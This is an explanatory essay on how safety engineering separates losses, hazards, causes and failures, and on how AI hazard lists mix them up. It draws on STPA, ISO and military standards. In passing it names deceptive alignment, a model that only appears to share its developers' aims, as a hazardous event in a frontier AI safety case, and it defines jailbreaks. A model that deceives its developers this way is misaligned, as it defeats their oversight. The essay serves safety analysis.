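# Causes, failure modes and losses mislabeled as hazards in AI hazard lists

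## Losses, hazards, causes and failures

Engineers write a hazard list to identify the dangerous conditions a system could get into, so that they can design and run the system to avoid them. People who build aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have used such lists for decades. Companies that develop artificial intelligence, and the regulators and researchers who study those companies, now write them too, under headings like "hazards", "risks" or "harms".

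AI hazard lists often mix different kinds of items, such as attacks on a model, mistakes the model makes, and crimes somebody might commit with its help. Safety engineers have separate words for these and handle each separately. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, observes that AI writers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the words have different meanings in the fields they come from.

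### The basic vocabulary

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for working out in advance how a system could do harm, is a good source for the vocabulary. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain it in the *STPA Handbook*, written for people who want to use the method on real projects. The analyst starts with the outcomes nobody wants and works back to their causes.

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas include death, injury, property damage, pollution, a leak of sensitive information, a damaged reputation and a failed mission. Engineers identify losses by asking stakeholders what they value and restating each answer as the loss of that thing. For example, a power company values electricity, so one of its losses is the loss of electricity.

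A system is a set of components that act together to achieve some goal. The system boundary is the line an analyst draws around the parts over which the designers have some control. The environment is everything outside that line that can affect whether a hazard becomes a loss. Where the line goes depends on who is looking and why. An airline sees an airport as check-in counters, ramps and taxiways, while a business with a shop there sees it as shops and customers, so they would draw different boundaries and analyse different systems.

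A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that designers can prevent and that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. International standards use the word more broadly. A cause is anything that contributes to a hazard, such as a broken part, a design flaw, a distracted operator or bad data.

### A nuclear plant, the wind and a city

Leveson and Thomas illustrate these terms with a nuclear power plant. Suppose the plant releases radioactive material, the wind carries it towards a nearby city, and people die. The deaths are the loss, the release is the hazard, and the wind and the city are part of the environment. If the material escaped because a valve failed, the failed valve is a cause, and so is the maintenance schedule that let it wear out.

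Although it took all of these together to kill anyone, the release is singled out because the designers can do something about it. They can add containment, monitor the valves, or change the process so that there is less material to escape. They can't control the wind, and they may have no say over where the city is. Leveson and Thomas give this as the primary reason for distinguishing hazards from losses. A loss can depend on parts of the environment that designers control only partly or not at all, but safety engineering aims to eliminate hazards or limit their effects, which requires some control.

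If the same release happened while the wind was blowing out to sea, nobody would die. An engineer who tracked only losses would record no problem, even though the plant behaved exactly as it did on the day of the accident, whereas one who tracked hazards would record the release. Leveson and Thomas say that if a hazard occurs even once, without an accident, the organisation should review its whole safety engineering process, because somebody believed that the design had ruled the hazard out.

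They also print a short hazard list for a nuclear plant. The losses are harm to people, contamination of the environment, damage to equipment and loss of electrical power generation. There are four hazards:

- release of radioactive materials, which can lead to all four losses
- reactor temperature too high, which can also lead to all four
- equipment operated beyond its limits, which can lead to equipment damage and lost generation
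- reactor shut down, which can lead only to lost generation

The last entry, reactor shutdown, is on the list because the stakeholders named lost generation as a loss, even though operators shut reactors down for safety. Without that loss, the entry would not belong on the list. A hazard list always depends on somebody's list of losses, so two competent teams with different losses in mind can write different hazard lists for the same plant.

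### Faults, failures and risk

Many engineers come to safety from reliability work, where they ask what might break. Khlaaf takes the vocabulary of reliability work from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international standard of software engineering terms, and warns that other standards and industries use the same words differently.

An error is a wrong system state, or a human action, that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the form an error takes in the software. A failure occurs when a system can no longer perform a required function, or can't perform it within specified limits. A failure mode is a particular way a component or function fails to meet its specification.

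Suppose a programmer at the plant makes an error by typing in the wrong pressure limit. The wrong number in the control software is a fault, and it may have no effect for years. If the pressure then passes the true limit and the software does not command the valve to close, that is a failure. An engineer might log the failure mode as "no close command at high pressure". There may still be no hazard if a second valve closes instead.

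A system can also reach a hazard, and then a loss, without any failure. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs unfolded during the descent as planned, which made them vibrate within the design limits. Sensors in the footpads detected the vibration and sent a brief signal to the computer, as required. The computer's program interpreted the signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines, as its specification required after a landing. By Leveson and Thomas's account, the spacecraft was still 40 metres up. It hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour.

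Every part of the lander worked as designed, so an analyst who examined only how each part might fail could have missed what destroyed the spacecraft. The hazard was "engines off while above the surface", a state of the whole lander that is dangerous whether or not any part has failed.

Leveson and Thomas give another example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When drivers parked on the ferries and switched off their engines, the motion of the ferries triggered the device, which disabled the cars. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

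Khlaaf points out that some AI researchers treat a system as safe if it does what its designers intended. In safety engineering that is not enough, because the intended behaviour can itself cause harm.

Risk usually means the severity of a harm combined with its probability. In an example from Khlaaf, the hazard is language model output that encodes bias that harms some groups more than others. Its risk combines a severity rating of "critical", because the output could contribute to physical or mental injury to several people, with a likelihood rating of "occasional", which means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. Revising these ratings would not change the hazard.

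Likelihood is the less reliable part of a risk rating. Khlaaf calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Leveson and Thomas would rather define risk without likelihood, by how well controls keep the system's behaviour safe, and they advise against inventing likelihoods that nobody can know. With or without a likelihood rating, an assessor needs a hazard to assign the risk to.

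### What a hazard list is for

The simplest way to use a hazard is to invert it into a requirement, which Leveson and Thomas call a safety constraint. For example, "the plant releases radioactive materials" becomes "the plant must not release radioactive materials". A further constraint can cover failed prevention by requiring the operators to detect any release and act to limit the loss. Both constraints deliberately leave out solutions such as valves or filters, because an engineer who settles on a solution this early may overlook a better one.

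Analysts also use each hazard as a starting point for finding causes. Leveson and Thomas give the example of TCAS, an aircraft device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. One hazard on its list is that TCAS causes or contributes to the pilot losing control of the aircraft. Inverting this hazard gives the requirement that, among other things, TCAS must not disrupt the pilot's work during critical phases of flight. The analysts then asked how it might still do so, and one answer was that it could issue distracting instructions during takeoff. The designers therefore gave pilots a mode that still displays nearby traffic but suppresses the instructions. But a pilot might use this mode at other times, so the fix created a new problem that required procedures and training.

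A hazard list is usually part of a risk register, which is an organisation's list of risks with their ratings and treatments, often just a spreadsheet. NZTA's *Risk register*, a guidance page from the New Zealand transport agency, describes the common layout. Each row holds one identified hazard, with columns for the details that determine the risk and for the actions taken and still to take. Australian rail operators must keep a register by law. ONRSR's *Safety Message* (2025), a notice from the country's rail safety regulator, mostly describes bad registers, with blank cells and likelihood scores that drop from 4 to 2 for no stated reason. Among other good practices, it recommends a consistent way of classifying hazards, incidents, causes and controls.

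The equivalent in safety engineering is the hazard log. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) separates accidents from hazards in the log and links them, because one hazard can lead to several accidents and several hazards can lead to the same accident. Safety requirements from the log go into the system's requirements document. Staff close an entry and record why, but never delete it, so that an auditor can later see who decided what.

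The UK Ministry of Defence warns that if hazards are poorly defined when first entered in the log, the need for a clear audit trail can make the records very difficult to reorganise later.

The log is also the main source for the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now both include safety cases in their AI safety frameworks.

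Feakins and colleagues sketch such a case for a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that claim they place two "hazardous events", their term for events that can cause harm. One is that the model has capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They argue that the developer controls each event during development, at deployment and afterwards, and each argument ends in a reference to test results or other data.

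If a hazard is missing from the initial list, no branch of an argument built like this deals with it, however good the evidence is elsewhere. Feakins and colleagues concede that it is currently unclear which hazardous events belong on the list for a frontier AI system.

### Four entries from a mixed list

Here is a short list of the kind someone might draw up for an AI chatbot:

1. Jailbreak
2. Hallucination
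3. Bioweapon attack
4. Biased training data

A jailbreak is a prompt or other trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. All four entries are real worries, and most people who work on AI would readily agree.

The list is hard to use. Inverting the third entry gives the requirement "there must be no bioweapon attack", but it is hard to say whether the chatbot's developer, the companies that sell laboratory supplies, or the police should meet it. The first and third entries might belong to the same sequence of events, in which a jailbreak yields instructions that help an attacker. A safety case with a separate branch for each would then argue much the same thing twice. The hallucination entry covers both a mistake in a bedtime story, which hurts nobody, and a mistake about a drug dose, which could kill. The fourth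 entry describes something that existed before anyone trained the model. The list also doesn't say whether the system is the model alone or the model with its filters, staff and users, so there is no boundary to check any of the four entries against.

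## Why the types should be kept apart

Leveson and Thomas derive three criteria for what belongs on a hazard list from their definition of a hazard. An entry must be a state or condition of the whole system, so a leaking pipe inside it or a storm outside it does not qualify. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. It must also be a state the designers want to prevent, which excludes anything the system has to do to be useful.

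The worst-case environment can be rare. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the textbook behind the method, Leveson (2011) counts two aircraft passing too close to each other as a hazard, even though both usually land safely.

### Writing a hazard and inverting it

Leveson and Thomas suggest writing every hazard as a system, an unsafe condition and a link to losses. In "aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight", the system is the aircraft and the condition is that they are closer together than the rules allow. The link is a set of reference numbers after the entry, which here refer to death or injury, damage to the aircraft, a failed mission and unhappy customers. If an analyst can't fill in the link, either the entry is not a hazard or the list of losses is incomplete.

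A safety constraint follows the same pattern, with a system, a condition to enforce, and a link back to the hazard. Here are four of their aircraft hazards, slightly reworded:

| Hazard | Losses it can lead to | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Too little thrust for controlled flight | Death or injury, damage | Enough thrust for controlled flight must be available |
| Loss of airframe integrity | Death or injury, damage | The airframe must stay intact under worst-case conditions |
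| Aircraft closer than the minimum separation to another object | Death or injury, damage | Aircraft must keep the minimum separation |
| Aircraft unable to take off on schedule | Cost of delays, lost sales | Aircraft must be able to take off within a set time of the scheduled departure |

The links need not run one to one. One constraint can prevent several hazards, and one hazard may need several constraints.

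Inverting an entry is also a quick way to check it. If the result is something a designer could work towards, the entry may well be a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" as an example of circular wording. It inverts to "aircraft must not experience unsafe flight", which is indisputable but gives a designer nothing specific to build to. The hazard list has to define what "unsafe" means for the system, so the definition can't use the word. Leveson and Thomas also advise against "unintended" and "accidental".

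Specialists make this mistake too. One of the hazards Leveson lists for air traffic control is an aircraft entering "an unsafe atmospheric region", although a later table specifies icing, wind shear and thunderstorms.

### Causes on the hazard list

Leveson and Thomas give "brake failure", "engine failure", "hydraulic leak" and "operator is distracted" as examples of causes that people write down as hazards. "Brake failure" can be roughly inverted into a requirement, "the brakes must not fail", which an engineer can work on by choosing better brakes or fitting a second set. But that requirement gives the engineer no reason to look beyond the brakes.

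The state that endangers the aircraft is that it doesn't slow down enough after landing, and this can happen with the brakes in perfect order. Leveson and Thomas work through a braking system with an automatic controller and find many ways to get there, including these:

- The wheels skim over the water on a wet runway, so braking does little.
- The anti-skid function makes the measured wheel speed drop to zero for a moment, and the controller's software registers the aircraft as already stopped.
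- A crosswind landing produces conflicting signals about whether the aircraft is on the ground.
- An earlier command put the brakes into an alternate mode that bypasses the controller.
- An attacker blocks the braking command.

A team that starts from "brake failure" could easily miss all five, whereas starting from "aircraft does not decelerate enough after landing" forces the team to ask what could cause that, and brake failure is one of several answers.

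Lists that include causes also get long. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten system-level hazards, and Leveson says that even the most complex system seldom has more than a dozen. These are rules of thumb from practice, based on the reasoning that a long list is harder to review and to check for gaps. A reviewer can ask whether there is any way to lose the aircraft that a list of eight entries doesn't cover, but hardly anyone would try this with two hundred. Leveson warns that a first list with too many refinements and causes often leads to a disorganised and incomplete analysis.

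Sub-hazards add the detail back later. Leveson and Thomas list ten under "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground", grouped by whether somebody has to control deceleration, acceleration or steering. One is too little deceleration on landing. Another is deceleration during takeoff once the crew can no longer stop safely. An entry such as "brake problem" would cover two opposite requirements, because the aircraft must brake in the first case and must not in the second.

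### Failures on the hazard list

Engineers who learned older methods often start by searching for failed parts or departures from a specification, and they describe hazards in those terms. Leveson and Thomas object that this assumes the specification is correct and that people will behave as the designers expected.

In controlled flight into terrain, a working aircraft flies into the ground with its crew in control. Leveson and Thomas use it as an example of a hazard that a search for technical failures may miss. An American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed this way near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The investigators named four causes, all pilot errors. One was that the crew did not go back to basic radio navigation when the flight management system, a navigation computer, became confusing and took up too much of their attention. Leveson thinks it would have been more useful to name a system that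 confused its operators at a critical moment. Both descriptions name causes. The hazard is that the aircraft gets too close to the ground away from a runway, and a team that starts from that hazard can look into both the crew and the computer.

Leveson and Thomas describe another case. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in Moscow in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which use the engines to slow an aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots assumed they would deploy as usual and applied high engine power, which pushed the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. As with the Mars Polar Lander, Leveson and Thomas blame the design rather than any component. A list of failure modes might well have included "reversers deploy in flight", which is also dangerous, and still not have covered this accident.

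The same change has happened in rocketry. Rising and Leveson (2018), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, write that early launch accidents often came from electrical shorts and mechanical failures, and that traditional methods reduced these. They attribute most modern launch accidents to design errors and other factors that don't depend on how reliable the parts are.

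The most common traditional method in aerospace is fault tree analysis. The analyst starts with a dangerous event, branches down to the component faults that could produce it, and combines their probabilities. Analysts usually leave software out of the tree because it doesn't wear out or break at random. So even a tree that starts with a correct hazard will miss software causes if its branches include only component faults.

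An analyst who looks at one component at a time can also miss hazards altogether. Leveson gives the example of an automatic door. The obvious hazard is that it closes on somebody, but in a burning building it could also trap people, and on a train it might open between stations. Studying the door alone wouldn't reveal which of these hazards matter, because that depends on the larger system. The train also needs two constraints that conflict. The doors must open only at a platform, but passengers must be able to get out anywhere in an emergency. Designers who write down both constraints can resolve the conflict early, while they still have design options.

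Khlaaf raises the same difficulty for AI, where the link between an individual failure and an accident is not obvious and may be hard to work out.

### Losses, bad weather and ordinary flight

Suppose the designers of a chemical plant list "residents near the plant die" as a hazard. Inverting this gives a constraint they can't enforce because, as with the nuclear plant, the deaths also depend on things outside their control. Leveson notes, for example, that people often move closer to such plants over the years for jobs or cheap land. A government that analyses the plant and the town together could control some of this through zoning and evacuation plans.

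Aviation regulators give similar advice, although their definition of hazard is broader and includes conditions in the environment. The *Safety Management Manual* (2018) of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, says that people often confuse hazards with their consequences, and that defining the hazard first makes the consequences easier to identify.

The 2009 edition of the *Safety Management Manual* argues this more fully, using the example of an airport whose signs are in disrepair. Somebody might record the hazard as "runway incursion", meaning an aircraft or vehicle on a runway where it shouldn't be. But unclear signs can also send aircraft down the wrong taxiway or vehicles into restricted areas, so a team that records only the incursion will probably fix only part of the problem. The manual also warns against describing consequences in extreme terms, because it is hard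 to think of any remedy for "loss of life" except cancelling the flight.

In STPA, the bad signs would be a cause, and Leveson lists runway incursion as a hazard. The two traditions therefore differ on which item to call the hazard, but the signs and the incursion should have separate entries under both.

Weather is the usual example of an environmental state. No one can meet the requirement "There must be no storms." Leveson and Thomas would write that the storm harms the aircraft, so the designers can either keep the aircraft away from storms or build it to withstand them.

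Dangers that the designers can't control may still be worth recording. Eclipse's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, a guide to using STPA on software, recommends documenting them because somebody else may have to manage the risk. The designers may also be able to limit the harm from a hazard they can't prevent.

"Aircraft in flight" is a different kind of mistake. It is a system state that could lead to a crash in a bad enough environment, so it arguably meets the first two criteria. But inverting it gives the constraint "aircraft must not fly". Leveson uses this example to argue against the common definition of a hazard as anything with the potential to do harm, because almost every system state has that potential. She instead chooses a state that is closer to the accident and that the system should never be in. For air traffic control, she chooses two aircraft being closer than the minimum separation.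 Leveson and Thomas treat landing the same way, and the hazard they name is that an aircraft can't slow down after it lands.

### Counting one danger three times

Mixing the types also distorts the numbers in a risk register. In an invented example, an airline expects its aircraft to decelerate too little after 10 of every million landings. Low hydraulic pressure causes 6 of these events, wet runways cause 3, and other causes account for 1. Each event has a single cause and costs £1 million, so the expected cost is £10 million. The airline's only other hazard is that aircraft can't take off on schedule, which has an expected cost of £12 million over the same million landings.

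Somebody now enters the braking hazard and its two main causes as three separate risks:

| Entry | Type | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft decelerates too little after landing | Hazard | £10 million |
| Low hydraulic pressure | Cause | £6 million |
| Wet runway | Cause | £3 million |
| Aircraft unable to take off on schedule | Hazard | £12 million |

The register now adds up to £31 million, but the airline expects to lose only £22 million. Braking is the smaller problem but looks like the bigger one, at £19 million against £12 million. A manager who divides the safety budget in proportion to cost would spend 61% of it on braking instead of 45%. If engineers then eliminate the hydraulic problem, the airline saves £6 million, but anyone who updates both affected rows will record a saving of £12 million.

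Keeping the causes and deleting the hazard leads to the opposite error. If the airline acted on every entry above £8 million, it would act on the braking hazard but on neither cause.

Many registers rank their entries without adding them up, so the inflated total wouldn't appear, but the same danger would still take up three places in the ranking.

Listing causes as risks can distort a ranking. Hillson (2000), writing for project managers in *Project risks*, says that mixing up causes, risks and effects is the most common error in identifying risks. He defines a risk as an uncertain event that would affect the project, and a cause as an existing fact, such as having six staff for a job planned for ten. If a team scores that fact as a risk, its probability is 100%, so it outranks things that only might happen. An effect such as "the project overspends" happens only if something else goes wrong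 first, so listing it gives the team nothing to plan against.

Hillson recommends putting all three into one sentence of the form "Because of [fact], [event] may occur, which would have [effect]." He bases this advice on consulting experience and doesn't report how often teams make the error or how much the sentence helps. His argument about certainty applies to only some of the causes on a hazard list. A wet runway or a hydraulic leak may or may not occur. The biased training data on the chatbot list is closer to his staff shortage, because it is a fact once somebody has trained the model on it.

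### Isn't this pedantry?

An engineer with a good checklist of causes will find real problems even if nobody has sorted the entries by type. Lukas and Clare (2011), in *Top 10 mistakes made in managing project risks*, say that a checklist makes sense for an organisation that repeatedly does similar projects, since most of the risks will be the same each time. The types are also hard to separate in practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that most methods for identifying risks produce information about sources, events and consequences together, and that the boundaries between them frequently overlap.

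The sceptic can also cite Leveson's own book. For a robot that services the heat tiles of the Space Shuttle, she lists "damage to the robot" as both a loss and a hazard. She says there is no right or wrong set of hazards, only a set that the stakeholders agree is important to avoid. She also considers identifying hazards the easy part of the work and says most of the mistakes and effort come later.

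A checklist contains only what somebody has already thought of, and better labels on its entries wouldn't change that. Lukas and Clare imagine a road builder with an excellent checklist who wins a contract for a road across an abandoned landfill. The landfill brings risks that no earlier road had, and a team that trusts the checklist won't look for them. Rising and Leveson describe the same weakness in preliminary hazard analysis, an early-stage method in which analysts usually check a list of standard hazards from similar systems. The resulting estimates are not useful when the new system differs significantly from the old ones.

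A checklist also presents causes one at a time. Nancy Leveson gave up one of her own terms for this reason. The 2011 textbook called what an analyst looks for in the last step of STPA "hazard causal factors", and the 2018 handbook calls them "loss scenarios". Shigeru Kanemoto, who ran a Japanese committee on the method, recalls in JASA's *STPA 分析での HCF（ハザード因果要因）から LS(損失シナリオ）への変遷の理由* (2025) that Leveson said during a 2015 visit to Japan that the old term had been a mistake because it led people to treat the causes of accidents as a checklist. The committee renamed its own prompts from "guide words" to "hint words".

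That is one person's memory of a conversation ten years earlier, but the handbook supports it. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in this step is listing single factors, such as "wheel speed sensor failure" or "loss of power", without a scenario that connects them to a hazard. An analyst who does this can easily miss how several factors act together.

Kanemoto illustrates the point with two Space Shuttle accidents. A seal failed on Challenger in 1986, and a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing in 2003. Adding seals to a checklist of parts after the first accident would not have protected Columbia. But many of the wider causes of the two accidents were similar. Those behind Challenger included political and economic pressure on decisions, poor reporting of problems and an ineffective safety programme.

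Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and many more. In some of these comparisons, a real accident had happened that the analysts hadn't been told about, and only STPA found its cause. However, Leveson and Thomas advocate the method, and the comparisons test all of it, including its model of who controls what and its systematic search for unsafe commands. The results therefore don't show how much of the benefit comes from keeping hazards and causes apart.

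Analysts can keep the types apart and still use checklists. For each hazard, they can go through the known causes, then look for other causes and for combinations. A team can also brainstorm freely and sort the entries afterwards.

At least one AI risk register already requires something like this. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) describes a register for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as databases and web browsers. Each risk must come from a specific element of the system, involve a failure mode, and result in at least one hazard from a fixed list. One entry is an agent that overwhelms a database with poor or repeated queries. The element is the agent's ability to manage files and data, the failure mode is a failure of the agent itself, and the resulting hazards concern the application and its infrastructure. Teams can also combine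 the three fields to identify new risks, but someone has to remove the combinations that make no sense, such as a tool malfunction in the agent's instructions.

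## How safety standards disagree about the word hazard

An entry that would be a mistake in an STPA analysis can be correct under another definition of "hazard", and safety standards contain several.

Suppose a self-driving car hits a woman on a crossing at night without braking because its perception system, the software that turns camera and radar signals into a picture of nearby objects, missed her. The car's hazard list includes "perception system misses a pedestrian". Under STPA, with the whole car as the system, this is a cause, and the hazard is that the car doesn't keep a safe distance from pedestrians. Engineers who follow other standards may classify both differently.

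### Sources of harm

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for committees that draft safety standards, has one of the broadest definitions of a hazard, a "potential source of harm". Feakins and colleagues take their vocabulary for frontier AI from this guide, including the term "hazardous event". The missed pedestrian fits "hazardous event" well, and it arguably fits "hazard" too, because almost everything that happened before the collision was a potential source of harm.

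The definition doesn't specify how far back in the chain of events a source of harm may be. Feakins and colleagues say it is well established that goal misspecification, or giving a system an objective that differs from what people want, is a hazard. They ask when it becomes a hazardous event, for example whether it must first threaten billions of dollars of damage, and who should decide. In STPA, goal misspecification would be a cause, because a system with the wrong objective has to do something before it endangers anyone.

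ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machinery, puts a hazardous situation between a hazard and harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard to robots that take spoken or written commands through a language model. A hazard is something like a hot surface, a sharp edge or a heavy load. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to the hazard, and harm is the injury that may follow. One of the paper's sample commands is to bring hot coffee to the user's daughter. The coffee is the hazard, the hazardous situation is the daughter being close enough for it to spill on her, and the harm is a burn.

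Obi and colleagues also formally define a hazardous situation as a system state *s* in which a person *p* is exposed to a hazard *η*. They define a command as safe if the robot passes through no foreseeable state of this kind while carrying it out.

The hazardous situation is therefore the closest match to a hazard in STPA, since both are states that designers try to keep the system out of. But the nuclear plant's release is a hazard in STPA even when the wind blows out to sea, whereas it is a hazardous situation only if somebody is exposed.

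Under ISO 12100, the moving car is the hazard, and the woman in its path on the crossing is in a hazardous situation. The missed detection is one reason the car didn't stop in time.

### Broken parts and working parts

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) summarises two standards used by carmakers that divide dangers by their origin. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that comes from a vehicle system malfunctioning relative to its intended design. Schnitzer and colleagues consider this definition suitable for road vehicles, where the danger usually comes from subsystems that don't work properly.

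If the car missed the woman because a camera cable had come loose, ISO 26262 applies. The missed detection is a malfunction, and the hazard is that the car doesn't brake when it should.

The detector may instead have worked as its developers built it, but they may have trained it on too few pictures of people at night. ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), applies to this case. Engineers using it define what the car is supposed to do, then try to reduce the number of driving situations in which they can't be sure the car will do it. The limits of machine-learning algorithms usually fall under this standard. The missed detection is then a shortcoming in a function that works as designed, and it is still a cause of the car not braking.

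An analyst who uses these standards must therefore know why the car failed to recognize the woman to decide which one applies. In STPA, the hazard is the same in both cases. The Mars Polar Lander would have fallen under a standard like ISO 21448, because all its parts worked.

Schnitzer and colleagues found neither definition suitable for AI in general, so they defined "AI hazards" as the underlying causes of an AI system's inability to maintain its intended functionality. As an example, they cite evidence that standard pedestrian detectors recognise light-skinned people significantly better than dark-skinned people. They call this unequal reliability an AI risk. The possible hazards include biased training data and a badly chosen loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training).

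All of these would count as causes in STPA. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this in their subtitle, which describes the method as managing the "root causes for AI risks". They want to tell developers what to fix, so they label each entry with the stages of development at which it arises, the kind of method that can address it, and whether it concerns the AI software or the whole application. A list of causes is useful for that purpose, but it becomes a problem when somebody copies it into a hazard log that uses another definition of hazard.

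The idea of a standard list of AI hazards came partly from the hazard list in the EU's machinery directive. A typical machinery hazard, such as an exposed blade, can injure someone directly, but biased training data can do so only through a model, a product and usually a decision made using that product.

### Conditions and contributing factors

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), uses terms much as STPA does. It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury or damage. Whatever triggers the hazard is a causal factor. The missed pedestrian would be a causal factor, and the hazard would be a car heading for a pedestrian without braking. Unlike STPA's definition of a hazard, this one doesn't require that designers be able to prevent the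 condition.

The military standard defines causes separately from hazards, but does not always require contractors to record them separately. Its minimum tracking record has fields for the hazard and the associated mishaps. Slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, show that the field for causal factors belongs to an optional task, so a contractor whose contract omits that task can meet the minimum without a field for causes.

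Aviation authorities use the word more loosely. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Handbook* (2000) defines a "contributory hazard" as an unsafe act or condition that contributes to an accident, and refers the reader to the entry for "cause". ICAO's *Guide to IRM Appendix A Terminology and Benefits of IRM* repeats the organisation's official definition of a hazard as a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an aircraft accident or incident.

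The words "contribute to" make the definition broad enough to include a crosswind on the runway, which no designer can prevent. SM ICG's *Hazard Taxonomy Examples*, written by an international group of aviation authorities, sorts hazards into four categories: environmental, technical, organisational and human. Under this approach, the missed pedestrian would be a technical hazard, and an overworked test team at the car company could be an organisational one.

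This breadth makes sense for the people who use it. An airline doesn't design its aircraft and can't change the weather, but it can tell pilots not to land when the crosswind is too strong, so it needs somewhere to record crosswinds. An STPA analyst would reach the same rule by starting with the aircraft leaving the runway and asking what could cause it.

Bow-tie analysis, a method common in the oil industry and aviation, uses the word in yet another way, for something that is often an ordinary part of the business, such as storing petrol or driving among pedestrians. The analyst draws a diagram with a "top event" in the middle, which is the moment when somebody loses control of the hazard, and puts the hazard above it. Threats that could cause the top event go on the left, consequences go on the right, and barriers that could stop the sequence go between them.

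Leveson rejects this kind of entry, using the example "aircraft in flight". A bow-tie analyst doesn't try to eliminate it, because the business depends on it. In a bow-tie, the top event is the nearest equivalent to an STPA hazard, and the missed pedestrian is a threat.

### The missed pedestrian under ten schemes

The table applies each definition to the entry "perception system misses a pedestrian", treating the whole car as the system. Some of the classifications are debatable because no standards body has ruled on this example and several of the schemes weren't designed for cars.

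| Scheme | Type of the missed pedestrian | What the hazard would be |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Cause | Car doesn't keep a safe distance from pedestrians |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Hazardous event, arguably also a hazard | Any potential source of harm, such as the moving car |
| ISO 12100 | Cause of a hazardous situation | The moving car |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunction, if something broke | Car doesn't brake when it should |
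| ISO 21448 | Shortcoming of a function that works as designed | Car doesn't brake when it should |
| MIL-STD-882E | Causal factor | Car heading for a pedestrian without braking |
| ICAO | Hazard | The missed pedestrian, and also darkness or rain |
| Bow-tie analysis | Threat | Driving among pedestrians |
| EN 50129, a railway standard | Cause for the car, hazard for the perception system | Car doesn't keep a safe distance from pedestrians |
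| Schnitzer and colleagues | Result of an AI hazard | Biased training data |

Most of the schemes treat the entry as some kind of cause, though they use different words for it. They disagree more about what the hazard is, with answers ranging from the training data to the act of driving.

### A cause for one team and a hazard for another

The 2018 edition of EN 50129, the European standard for the safety of electronic railway signalling, defines a hazard as a "condition that could lead to an accident" (NEN, 2018). It also resolves some of these disagreements by making hazards depend on where the analyst draws the system boundary, so the cause of a hazard at system level can be a hazard at subsystem level.

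The companion standard EN 50126, which covers railways more generally, takes the same approach. CENELEC's *prEN 50126-2* (2012), a draft of its second part, includes a diagram titled "Definition of hazards with respect to the system boundary". The annex of EN 50129 that contains the rule follows the final version of that part.

Here is how the rule would work for the car, if one company builds it, another supplies the perception system and a third supplies the training data:

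| Company | Its system | Hazard | One cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | The whole car | Car doesn't keep a safe distance from pedestrians | Perception system reports a clear road when a pedestrian is there |
| Perception supplier | Sensors and detection software | Perception system reports a clear road when a pedestrian is there | Training data contains too few pedestrians at night |
| Data supplier | The dataset and the process that produces it | Training data contains too few pedestrians at night | Staff collected most of the pictures in daylight |

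The cause in each row is the hazard in the next. All three companies can describe the same accident correctly and still disagree about whether failing to detect the pedestrian is a hazard.

The rule doesn't allow a company to put all of these entries on one hazard list. Once the perception supplier has drawn its boundary, biased training data is a cause and an injured pedestrian is a loss. If the supplier also records the carmaker's hazard, it should mark that entry as higher-level and link it to the supplier's own hazard.

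The link also matters when engineers add up rates. Under EN 50129, each hazard can have a tolerable rate, which engineers divide among the functions that could cause it. Suppose a railway accepts a hazard at most 10 times in a billion hours, and either of two functions could cause it alone. One function might get a limit of 6 and the other a limit of 4. These limits are shares of the original 10, so adding all three figures in a register would count the same risk more than once, as the airline did when it counted its braking problem three times.

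EN 50129 lets each railway operator choose the level at which it defines hazards, so the level can vary even within one industry. An operator may set either a few broad targets or detailed ones for individual safety functions.

### Developers who don't know the final product

A company that trains a general-purpose model might object that it can't write a hazard list, because hazards lead to losses and losses depend on what the product does. The same model may end up in a homework app, a hospital or a power station. On this view, the developer can only list causes, such as "model gives false answers", and leave it to whoever builds the product to identify the hazards.

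Khlaaf gives some support to this objection. She argues that general models have no defined operating conditions, and that they have so many possible applications that evaluating their risk and safety has become intractable.

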